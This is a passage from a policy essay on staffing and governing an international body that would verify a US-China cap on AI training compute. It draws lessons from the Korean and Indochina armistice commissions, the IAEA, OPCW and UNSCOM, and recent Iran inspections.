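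Russia is the more relevant case, because it is a nuclear power with a veto in the Security Council. It lost its seat on the OPCW's Council in an election in 2023. At the Council's session in March 2026, Britain accused it of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals", according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Russia has stayed in the organisation and makes its own accusations against Ukraine. It was counting on a visit by OPCW experts in 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia's *Следствие везли* (2026). But membership is easy for Russia as long as nobody demands to see inside a Russian laboratory. An AI body would routinely demand such access, so the Russian example may be too reassuring.

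Governments also walk out of bodies in which nobody can outvote them. The UN Command suspended the inspections in Korea after three years of tied votes. It had lost one important argument, over the strict reading of "the same type" of aircraft, which gives the critics some support, but its main complaint was that the commission could not act against the north. Canada left the 1973 commission, where every member had a veto, for similar reasons. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* records the complaint of the Canadian foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that Polish and Hungarian protectiveness towards the communist side made the commission far from good. Reuters' *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal* (1973) reports him saying that observers could only hope the parties were sincere. A veto may therefore keep the accused party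 on a commission but drive out the side that wants inspections.

The risk of a walkout probably grows with the stakes of the vote. A government can tolerate an inspection that it has some power to manage, and quitting to avoid one would look like a confession. It is far more likely to leave over a verdict that brings penalties. An AI body could therefore start inspections without a vote and let the inspectors determine the facts, but require very broad agreement, or even unanimity, before the council orders a response. Requiring unanimity there would do less harm than it did in Korea, because a power that believed it had been cheated would already have the inspectors' report and could respond without the council's permission by resuming its own training runs.

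The 1973 protocol let a member of the commission withdraw on three months' notice. Three months is about the length of a large training run, so signatories to an AI agreement would want a longer notice period, with inspections continuing throughout.

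## Which states could be neutral between the United States and China?

Almost any country could count as neutral under the Korean armistice, because the only requirement was that its combat troops had not fought in the war. Alliances, sympathies and arms deliveries did not matter, so each side could nominate friendly countries.

Americans came to resent the result. Fred Iklé, who had called the Korean commission worse than useless, also wrote, as Jonsson quotes him, that it "was neither neutral" nor supervisory. It was not neutral because communist Poland and Czechoslovakia held half the votes, and it was not supervisory because North Korea could easily block access. Better members would have fixed only the first problem. Iklé does not mention here that the UN Command had picked the other half, Sweden and Switzerland. Those two sometimes voted against American interests, as they did over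 replacement aircraft, while Poland and Czechoslovakia rarely voted against communist interests.

An AI agreement could copy the Korean test by calling a state neutral if it had never trained a system above the agreed cap. Belarus would pass, and so would Norway, a NATO member. A stricter test would exclude formal allies of either power, but a state without an alliance can still have a lot to lose by voting against Washington or Beijing.

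### India in the chair

India would have passed the stricter test in 1954. It belonged to no military alliance, and that April it had signed an agreement with China that set out five principles of peaceful coexistence.

India still had its own aims in Vietnam. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, regarded the war against France as a fight against colonial rule. He also wanted to keep Cold War alliances out of Southeast Asia, where the United States was about to organise one. If the ceasefire collapsed, India might have American bases on one side and a Chinese army on the other. India therefore had reason to keep the commission going and to avoid an open break with either Vietnamese government. That would help explain its compromises over access and its slowness to publish findings.

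By 1962 India's friendship with China had ended. The Dalai Lama had fled to India in 1959, and Indian and Chinese soldiers had clashed on the border that year. This quarrel may have influenced India's vote against North Vietnam in June 1962. The war between India and China did not cause the vote, because it began only in October.

After its defeat by China in 1962, India asked the United States for weapons and received some, but its hostility to China did not lead it to vote consistently with Canada. It held back the legal report of 1963 and sided with Poland over the American bombing in 1965. It was buying Soviet fighter aircraft by then, and it relied on the Soviet veto when the Security Council discussed Kashmir. Some Indian officials also hoped that an independent-minded North Vietnam would resist Chinese influence.

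Canadian officials had hoped that India, a fellow Commonwealth democracy, would weigh cases as a court does, and they were disappointed to find it looking after its relations with its neighbours and suppliers. But Canada's own delegation had instructions to encourage non-communist governments, so they were disappointed partly because India did not share this bias.

Ramesh Thakur, who tabulated the three delegations' decisions, distinguished between treating Canada, India and Poland as three comparable members and as representatives of three ideologies. If they were comparable, an observer could count each member's votes against North and South and call the most even record the most neutral. If each represented an ideology, India's votes expressed nonalignment, which was a foreign policy like those of Canada and Poland. An even record would then show that India had followed its policy, not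 that its findings were correct. Suppose one camp counts 60,000 chips in a data centre and the other insists on the declared 40,000. A member that proposes the midpoint, 50,000, is wrong if either camp is right.

South Vietnam eventually rejected India as chair. In August 1971 India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, which along with China was North Vietnam's main arms supplier. In January 1972 India raised its mission in Hanoi to an embassy but left its mission in Saigon at a lower rank. The South Vietnamese government refused to admit the next Indian chairman. The Indian delegation had to leave Saigon that autumn, and the Paris agreement a few months later gave India no seat.

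### Members who changed sides

Poland and Czechoslovakia moved much further than India did when they turned to the West after 1989, and neither had to break the armistice to do so. The Czechs and Slovaks agreed that the Czech Republic would take over Czechoslovakia's seat on the Korean commission, but North Korean threats forced the Czechs out of their camp in April 1993. In November 1994 the North Korean foreign ministry told Poland that its appointment no longer had legal effect, and the Poles had to leave in 1995.

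The armistice counted Poland and Czechoslovakia as neutral because their troops had not fought in Korea, and that was as true in 1994 as in 1953. But North Korea had accepted Swedish and Swiss members on the understanding that two countries friendly to it would also be members, and it no longer had two. Its complaint was reasonable in that respect, even though the armistice gave it no right to expel anyone.

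Of the four states that the armistice called neutral, only Switzerland is still outside NATO. Poland and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, and Sweden joined in 2024. Sweden has also taken a side on AI. On 17 March 2026, its foreign minister signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on chips and AI supply chains (Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative*, 2026).

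An AI agreement could let each camp replace its own nominees instead of naming the member countries. Under that rule, North Korea could have nominated two new friendly states and kept the commission balanced. But a camp could also dismiss a nominee for signing an unwelcome report. Fixed terms of a few years, with replacement only at the end of a term, would limit both this risk and the imbalance that arises when a nominee changes sides.

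### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

Most countries that might be neutral have already joined an AI group led by the United States or China. Seven countries signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration at its launch in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, an American technology think tank. Some lists also include Paraguay and Portugal. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists 28 of them, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the other, Pakistan.

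China Central Television reported that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. The total had reached 38 by 3 November, according to an official cited in IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). No country ratified the agreement until November, when China did, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

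Neither grouping is a military alliance, and signing a supply-chain declaration does not commit a government to vote with Washington. But the lists are a fair first check on six countries that people might suggest as neutral.

| State | Pax Silica | WAICO | What it could lose in Washington | What it could lose in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Signed | No | Access to advanced chips; its largest export market | Electronic parts for its factories; calm on a disputed border |
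| Brazil | No | Founder | Cloud services; relief from tariffs | The largest buyer of its exports |
| Singapore | Signed at launch | Invited | Access to advanced chips; military cooperation | Its largest trading partner |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed | No | Licences for advanced chips; American military protection | Oil sales and trade |
| Switzerland | No | No | Access to advanced chips; fighter aircraft on order | A free-trade agreement |
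| South Africa | No | Founder | Cloud services; trade access | Its largest trading partner; Huawei network equipment |

India is now an unlikely choice. China accepted it in 1954, but Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on their border in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and other Chinese apps. In November 2026 India also signed the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led initiative to protect the technologies and supply chains behind AI (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). Officials from ten countries signed it, including Singapore and the Emirates (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Half of the six candidates have thus joined an American effort against the unauthorised transfer of AI technology, and Chinese officials would assume that it is aimed mainly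 at China.

Singapore has tried to keep its options open. Its ministry for digital development, MDDI, told parliament that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements. Singapore also lets American ships and aircraft use its bases, so Beijing might be more willing to let it host talks than to let it cast the deciding vote.

Brazil and South Africa have the opposite problem, though both have more American ties than their WAICO membership suggests. Brazil's alignment could also shift with each election. Jair Bolsonaro courted Trump, while Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who replaced him in 2023, has preferred the BRICS group of emerging economies, to which China belongs. South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up, and it let international inspectors check, which is a useful precedent. But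 its relations with Washington were so bad in 2025 that the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg.

Switzerland is the only one of the six on neither list, but it relies on American technology. Its national supercomputer, Alps, runs on more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule left Switzerland off a list of 18 close partners that could buy such chips without limits, though the Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before it took effect. Switzerland also adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, after which Russia stopped treating it as neutral. If Russia held a Chinese-aligned seat, it might object to Switzerland as a neutral member.

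### What a chip licence can buy

The United States can reward a friendly vote more easily than it could in 1962, because it controls the supply of advanced chips, which many governments urgently want. Pax Silica members get preferred access to these chips, and outsiders face tighter export controls, according to Gulf News' *Pax Silica*. Entrepreneur India's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) mentions a trial "concierge service" that helps signatories buy American chips. According to a headline listed beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, Washington relaxed chip curbs for the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict. If Washington can trade chips for help in a war, it can presumably also trade them for a vote on an inspection.

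The United States can also withdraw access to AI models. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its leading models to American nationals. The order was short-lived, but it showed foreign customers that they could lose access.

China's organisation offers less so far. China has promised 5,000 training opportunities over five years, or about 26 a year for each of 38 members if divided equally. It has also promised centres for AI applications and wider access to its weather-warning system. Chinese companies offer cheap models, and trade with China matters far more to most of these governments than any training course.

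Some governments want to deal with both sides. Malaysia's former trade minister said that neutrality included access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Indonesia's economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said China's WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with the American Pax Silica. Kazakhstan joined both. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) records that its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica documents on 25 June. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO document in Shanghai, according to the broadcaster TV BRICS.

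American officials may not tolerate this for long. In January Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, said he did not want a "purity test", but a later draft letter to partner governments, seen by Reuters, warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". If Washington enforced that view, the countries best placed to sit between the camps could no longer do so.

Would-be neutrals that host data centres also have their own interest in the inspection rules. An Indonesian campus on the island of Batam is due to run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027, according to Wong and colleagues. Even if each were only as fast as a leading chip from 2023, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the illustrative cap used earlier, in just under seven days. An Australian company will operate the campus, and a Singapore-based company is helping to develop it. An Indonesian delegate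 would therefore vote on inspection rules for sites in Indonesia, with foreign investors watching, and might resist intrusive inspections for reasons unrelated to Washington or Beijing.

### Who would sit on China's side?

The United States has more than enough qualified allies to fill its seats. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are all close allies with experts in chips or large computing systems. China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, which is not a plausible inspector of data centres.

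WAICO is the obvious place to look for alternatives, but most of its members are not Chinese allies. Vietnam has a long-running dispute with China in the South China Sea, and Kenya and Oman both cooperate with the American military. Belarus, Cambodia, Laos, Pakistan and Russia are more plausible. Pakistan buys most of its weapons from China but has also been improving its relations with Trump. The United States would not accept Iran.

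Russia has the most to offer technically but would be the hardest candidate to accept as neutral. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said it was one of the few countries with its own large language models and hoped to use WAICO to promote them abroad. American officials would probably refuse it, as the UN Command refused the Soviet Union in 1952. Chinese officials might not be enthusiastic either, since Russian inspectors would have their own reasons to study both countries' data centres.

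China could solve this by taking one of its own seats, with the United States doing the same. That would depart from the commissions in Korea and Indochina, which had no great powers as members. Alternatively, China might prefer fewer aligned seats and more nonaligned ones, because more countries are friendly to it than allied with it. Giving the two camps the same number of seats would equalize their votes but not their knowledge.

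### Could nonaligned states inspect advanced AI?

The available evidence on expertise is crude. Tortoise Media, a British publisher, ranks countries by AI capacity in innovation, implementation and investment. Starr reports that in the December 2025 index, the United States came first, China second and Singapore third. Malaysia was 24th, Brazil 25th and Russia 29th, and no other founding member of WAICO was in the top thirty. The index reflects national industries, but a country with a small AI industry may still have a few excellent engineers.

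A verification body might need only a few neutral states. Suppose it has 40 large sites to visit four times a year, with six inspectors spending five days at each. That makes 4,800 days of inspection work a year, or 9,600 if preparation and reports take the same time again. If each inspector works 220 days a year, the body would need about 44 inspectors. If nonaligned states supplied a third of them, they would need to provide 15 people, or five from each of three countries.

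Finding five people who can tell whether someone has altered the job records is harder than finding five engineers. Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers and produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year, according to Wong and colleagues, and the best can earn far more at the companies the body would inspect. Many would also have trained on American hardware and software, which could leave them less prepared to inspect a Chinese site that uses Huawei chips. Training could fix that within a year or two. Until then, the nonaligned inspectors would depend on colleagues from the two camps to explain what they were seeing, so they would struggle to settle disagreements between those colleagues.

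### Allowing for a known bias

Perhaps none of this matters much, because other governments can allow for a bias they know about. Suppose a government thinks it as likely as not that a state has cheated. Suppose also that an even-handed council member votes to find a violation 60 per cent of the time when a state has cheated and 10 per cent when it has not, while a friend of the accused does so 30 per cent and 2 per cent of the time. If the even-handed member votes for a violation, the chance that the state cheated rises from 50 to 86 per cent. If the friend does, it rises to 94 per cent, because the friend so rarely votes that way when the state is innocent.

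The friend's vote to acquit is much weaker evidence, lowering the chance of cheating only to 42 per cent, against 31 per cent after an acquittal by the even-handed member. On this reasoning, Canada's votes to censure South Vietnam were better evidence than Poland's, and a body full of partisans can still produce a few very persuasive findings of cheating. But it can't convincingly clear the innocent, which is most of what a verification body has to do if both powers comply.

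The calculation also assumes that the bias is known and roughly constant, but India's bias changed. A foreign ministry that had estimated it from India's votes up to 1961 would have been wrong in 1962, and one that updated its estimate then would have been wrong again by 1965. The effect of a bargain over chip licences would be even harder to allow for, because neither party would announce the bargain.

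States with their own interests at stake may still be useful on a council. Indonesia, Brazil and the Emirates want different things from AI, so neither power could count on all of them for every vote. Countries that host data centres know what their customers will accept and could help write workable access rules. All these states would also suffer if an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of a dangerous system, so they have a reason to want honest inspections even when they dislike offending a supplier.

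The United States and China could choose neutral members without agreeing on which countries are neutral. Parties to a commercial arbitration often choose arbitrators from a list by striking the names they will not accept. The two governments could start with twelve countries and strike up to four each, which would leave at least four that both could tolerate. India and Russia would probably be struck early. Switzerland and Kazakhstan might remain, but partly because they have avoided offending either power, and voting to find a violation would offend one of the two.

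## Could professional international staff avoid both problems?

A verification body that cannot find enough neutral governments could try to hire neutral people. Its inspectors would come from many countries, but the organisation would pay them and could dismiss them. They would answer to one head, follow the same procedures at every site and finish a technical report before any government voted on what it meant. Such a team would have less reason than the officers in Korea to split along camp lines, because its members would not report to a foreign ministry.

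The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked roughly this way since 1957. Under Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, the director general and the staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to influence them. The director general must put efficiency, technical competence and integrity ahead of geographical spread when hiring. Staff may not disclose industrial secrets they learn at work.

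Under Article XII of the IAEA's statute, inspectors who find a state breaking its obligations tell the director general, who must pass their report to the Board of Governors, a council of 35 states. In Korea, the member states' delegates had to evaluate a team's report before it could go further, and a tied vote stopped it. IAEA governors can disagree with a report, but they cannot stop it from reaching them.

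The Board appoints the director general for four years, with the approval of the full membership, and has authority over the office. IAEA inspectors are therefore independent of any single government but not of governments acting together. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets similar rules for the OPCW and adds that only citizens of member states may serve as inspectors.

Much of the routine work leaves little room for opinion. IAEA inspectors weigh nuclear material, compare the result with the plant's records, and wipe surfaces with cotton swabs. Laboratories in several countries then analyse the swabs without knowing where they came from.

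### Khrushchev's three secretaries

Khrushchev wanted a three-member board to head the UN because he did not believe in impartial officials. In July 1960 the UN sent troops to the newly independent Congo, and he accused the Secretary-General, the Swede Dag Hammarskjöld, of using them against the elected government. He told the General Assembly on 3 October that no one man could serve the capitalist, socialist and neutral states at once, according to the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). He said the West would understandably have no faith in a Secretary-General from a socialist country, and asked why socialist countries should trust the West's candidate.

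Khrushchev publicly called Hammarskjöld prejudiced. The Wilson Center's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960) shows that nine days earlier he had told Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that he had nothing against Hammarskjöld personally. He said the Soviet government would have accepted Hammarskjöld if the West had nominated him for its own seat in a three-member executive. The private argument is stronger because it applies to any single head, however honest. Nasser replied that a Secretary-General's conduct depended on the powers he was given and on the people who carried out his decisions.

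Khrushchev expected critics to say that three heads would paralyse the UN. He answered that the three would have to look for decisions that respected everyone's interests, and that the West could no longer impose one-sided decisions anyway. His answer reasonably describes diplomacy, but it does not suit inspection, because three officials cannot settle a fact such as the date a jet reached Uiju by taking account of each other's interests.

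The Soviet Union nevertheless applied the idea to inspection. On 21 March 1961 its negotiator at the nuclear test-ban talks in Geneva proposed a council of three to replace the single administrator Moscow had already accepted for the treaty. All three would have to agree to any action, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1961). In *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, called this an absolute veto on the control system. He and his colleagues speculated that Moscow had made a demand it knew was impossible so that Washington would be blamed for ending the talks.

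At their Vienna summit in June, Khrushchev told President Kennedy that the three-person plan, which the press called the troika, was not negotiable, according to Time's *The Three Horses*. The plan would have given neutral states a third of the posts and a veto, but the magazine reported that few of them supported it. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, the hardest to detect from abroad, and had no inspectorate.

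### Hammarskjöld's answer

*The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld 1961), a lecture given at Oxford, responds to a remark by Khrushchev, reported by the journalist Walter Lippmann, that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld argued that a Secretary-General cannot be neutral in the sense of never taking a position on a disputed question, because the UN's members give him vague instructions on matters they disagree about. But he thought an official could be neutral in another sense, by keeping national interests and ideology out of his decisions, just as a judge has sympathies like anyone else and must stop them from influencing the verdict.

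Two weeks later he put it more briefly at a press conference: "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action".

Khrushchev's objection has some force here, because a litigant can appeal a judge's verdict but the Soviet Union had nowhere to appeal Hammarskjöld's decisions. The objection is weaker against inspectors. Hammarskjöld was directing troops in a civil war under a one-paragraph mandate, whereas an inspector who counts chips or weighs uranium can have a colleague check the result. The inspectorate still has to use personal judgement when it decides which site to visit, how long to argue at a locked door and whether an explanation is credible.

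Hammarskjöld also worried about who paid the staff. Some governments wanted to replace career officials with people on loan for a year or two. The commission that prepared the UN had warned in 1945 that such people could not put the international interest first while they depended on their national administrations "for their future". Hammarskjöld accepted some staff on loan for technical tasks but thought serious strains were likely once more than about a third of the staff were on loan.

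Career staff also came under pressure from their governments. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of American citizens working at the UN. The UN agreed to consider information from governments but refused to dismiss anyone on a government's suspicion alone.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

Most inspectors on the UN Special Commission, which the Security Council set up in 1991 to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, were on loan from governments that kept paying their salaries, a practice Hammarskjöld had advised against. The loans let the commission recruit weapons specialists quickly. It supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, and in 1995 its questioning helped force Iraq to admit that it had made biological warfare agents.

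In the autumn of 1997 Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. The commission's chairman, Richard Butler, withdrew almost all the others so that Iraq could not choose its inspectors by nationality, and the teams returned about a week later. Iraq's claim that some inspectors were spies turned out to have some basis. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission's eavesdropping on Iraqi communications for purposes beyond disarmament. By then the inspectors had left, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let the commission back.

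The Security Council replaced UNSCOM, its first inspection commission for Iraq, in December 1999, by 11 votes to none with Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstaining. Staff of the new commission had to be UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not trade information for it. In under four months of inspections in 2002 and 2003, his teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons, though he did not declare Iraq free of them. The IAEA was inspecting Iraq's nuclear sites at the same time. On 7 March 2003 it told the Council that documents supplied by the United States, purporting to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, were not authentic. Inspectors on loan from the US government might have found that harder to announce. The United States invaded thirteen days later, and its own search found no stockpiles.

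A professional inspectorate still needs information from governments, because it cannot match their satellites and spies. Under the IAEA's Statute, each member should provide whatever information would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", so a government can share what hurts its rivals and withhold the rest. Inspectors can test a tip once they have it, as the IAEA did with the Niger papers, but governments might never send them tips about allies.

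### Naming the culprit

After the first few years of Syria's civil war, few governments other than Syria and its allies doubted that chemical weapons were being used there, but the OPCW's inspectors had no mandate to say who was using them. A joint UN and OPCW team had that task until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal after the team had blamed the Syrian government. Britain and its allies then took the question to a vote of the OPCW's member states, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to set up an attribution team within the OPCW. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame.

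The inspectors' terms of employment had not changed, but work that Russia had ended in one forum resumed in another over its objection. That November, Russia and China tried to have experts review the decision and lost, and the budget passed by 99 to 27. To the losing side, the professional staff looked like an instrument of the majority that had written their new mandate.

The OPCW's investigation of the attack on Douma in April 2018 showed another weakness, the lack of a published place for technical dissent. Its final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Two months later an internal engineering assessment leaked, in which one inspector argued that the gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Russia and Syria used the leak to accuse the organisation of suppressing evidence.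 The OPCW replied that the inspector had not been part of the official team and had worked without its full evidence, and in 2023 a new OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force. The evidence favours the organisation's conclusion, but the dispute was damaging partly because the inspector had no official way to publish a disagreement, whereas members of the 1954 commission for Vietnam could write minority reports.

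Governments can also remove the head of the staff. In April 2002 the United States got the OPCW's members to dismiss the first director-general, José Bustani, two years after they had reappointed him without opposition. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Washington accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to office.

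### Iran and the IAEA

States have a say in which professionals may enter. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there, and the state may object at any time after accepting someone. The agency must then propose another person. Under the IAEA's rules on inspectors, if a state refuses so often that it impedes inspections, the director general may refer the matter to the Board. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter in that a host can no longer remove anyone from the team once it has received notice of an inspection.

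In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors who specialized in uranium enrichment. The IAEA (2023) reported that this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, and acknowledged that its safeguards agreement with Iran formally allowed the withdrawal.

The agency's staff continued a long investigation into uranium particles that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Israel, which was hostile to Iran, had prompted part of it when its prime minister publicly named one of the sites in 2018. But the staff based their finding on laboratory results, and Iran had to account for them. On 31 May 2025 the staff sent member states a damning report. On 12 June the Board declared Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to *Big step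 as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations* (Kyabram Free Press, drawing on Reuters).

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran accused the IAEA of providing a justification for the attack, according to Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025). The vote probably did not cause the attack, because UN Geneva was already mentioning rumours of one on the day of the vote. The IAEA (2025) resolution had praised the inspectors' "professional, independent and impartial efforts", which would not have made Iran trust them more.

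Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, with 221 of the 223 members present voting in favour, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. From 2 July, inspections needed the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. The Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* reports that Iran expelled the inspectors on 4 July. The National's *UN nuclear inspectors leave Iran* (2025), written that day, reports diplomats' fears for the inspectors' safety and says the agency had not yet received official notice of any suspension.

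Iran and the IAEA agreed on 9 September 2025 to restart cooperation. At the end of that month, UN sanctions returned at the request of Britain, France and Germany, under a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that could not be vetoed, and Iran said it would suspend its agreement with the IAEA (Arms Control Today, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). Iran formally cancelled the agreement after the IAEA Board's next resolution, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). The Board has voted twice more since then (Reuters, *IAEA board passes resolution*, 2026; The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026).

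| Date of Board vote | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 (Russia, China, Burkina Faso) | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must comply fully and account for its enriched uranium | 19 | 3 (Russia, China, Niger) | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran must declare its remaining stocks and let inspectors verify them | 21 | 3 (Russia, China, Niger) | 10 |
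| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 (Russia, China, Niger) | 8 |

Each resolution would have passed even if every abstaining state had voted no, so the Board was never deadlocked. When it had last reported Iran to the Security Council, in February 2006, Russia and China were among the 27 states that voted in favour, and sanctions followed. The Statute's rules on staff and voting were the same in both years, but Russia and China had changed sides, and their vetoes now make new penalties unlikely.

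Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the meeting that no technical obstacle prevented access. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the American president threatens its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran has grounds for this fear, since the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, but the fear is also convenient for Iran.

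The agency last accounted for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month, and it has missed about seventeen checks. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

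### What the professionals added

The IAEA's staff found physical traces that the host could not explain and sent a single report on them to the governments that had to decide. The Korean commission never managed to establish as much about the northern jets. The IAEA's report could not be blocked the way the four Poles and Czechoslovaks on an eight-man team could block one in Korea. In Iraq, professional staff were right about the weapons when several governments were wrong.

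The inspectors could not make anyone open a building or act on a report. Tehran had shut them out of the damaged sites much as the northern command had withheld the log book at Uiju, and the Security Council was as divided over Iran as Britain and the Soviet Union had been over Vietnam in 1962. In an interview by Gevorgyan (2026), *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, the former IAEA official Tariq Rauf asks critics to distinguish the agency's staff from the member states that fund and instruct them. The distinction is fair, but an accused government gains little by making it. Iran's ambassador called the resolution of September 2026 a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality, although the governors, not the staff, had voted for it.

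A mixed team with Russian and Chinese inspectors might have been a little more welcome in Tehran, but it would not have removed the threat of air strikes, which is the reason Iran now gives.

### Hiring inspectors for AI

The rough estimate for an AI body was 44 inspectors for 40 large sites. That is far fewer than the IAEA has, but the people who could do the job are concentrated in unusually few companies. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international oversight could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because the largest training runs need huge and visible infrastructure. Most people who have managed such a run therefore learned how at one of the companies they would inspect, and most of those companies are American or Chinese.

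Money is the easiest problem to solve. A mid-career UN professional takes home very roughly $100,000 to $150,000 a year. An engineer who has run large training jobs can earn several times as much at an American laboratory, and a few earn millions. Paying all 44 inspectors $600,000 each would cost $26.4 million a year. That is less than one per cent of the $3 billion cost of the 100,000 chips in a single large data centre, at about $30,000 a chip. The obstacle is the UN's common pay scale, which follows that of the best-paid national civil service. An AI body would need its own scale, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have.

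Conflicts of interest are harder to solve with money. A former laboratory employee may hold shares that would rise if inspectors caught a competitor cheating. The body could make recruits sell their shares, though shares in private companies can be hard to sell. It could also bar them from inspecting a former employer for some years, but an engineer may no longer recognise how a company would hide a training run after three years away from the work. Inspectors also have to think about their next job. The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years, and an AI inspector on such a contract would probably expect to return to industry. Hammarskjöld's warning about officials who depend on their governments for their future applies equally to engineers who depend on a company for theirs. One remedy would be to pay departing inspectors for a year or two on condition that they stay away from the firms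 they inspected.

Professional staff would also be subject to their home governments' laws. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work. American export rules can treat explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so an American inspector might need a licence to discuss a chip cluster with a Chinese colleague. The agreement would have to exempt inspectors from both kinds of law, and each government would have to believe that the other was honouring the exemption. Excluding Americans and Chinese would avoid this problem but lose much of the expertise.

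Even honest inspectors would learn valuable secrets. Iran complained to the IAEA this autumn that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed the need to keep the agency's work confidential. A leading laboratory's training methods could be worth far more than that to a competitor. An oath of secrecy is weak protection against such sums, particularly because international officials usually have immunity for their official acts. The body could limit the damage by sending inspectors in pairs, letting them read job records only on the host's premises and using devices for some measurements.

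A small staff also makes refusals more powerful. Suppose six of the 44 inspectors know Huawei's systems well enough to tell whether someone has edited the job records. China could refuse two of them and remove a third of the group, the same proportion Iran removed in 2023. An AI agreement could give each state a fixed number of refusals, to use when an inspector joins the list, not when an inspection is expected.

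The two powers would still have to agree on one head, which raises Khrushchev's question again. The UN Charter gives each permanent member of the Security Council a veto over the choice of Secretary-General. Hammarskjöld recalled that its drafters wanted the veto to apply only to the appointment, and that they rejected a three-year term as too short for an independent officeholder. An AI body could follow them by requiring American and Chinese consent to appoint a head for a single term of, say, seven years. Bustani's case suggests that dismissing the head should also require both powers' consent. If they could not agree on a successor, the incumbent should stay on, since otherwise either power could shut down the inspectorate by rejecting every candidate.

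## Could technical automation take the place of inspectors?

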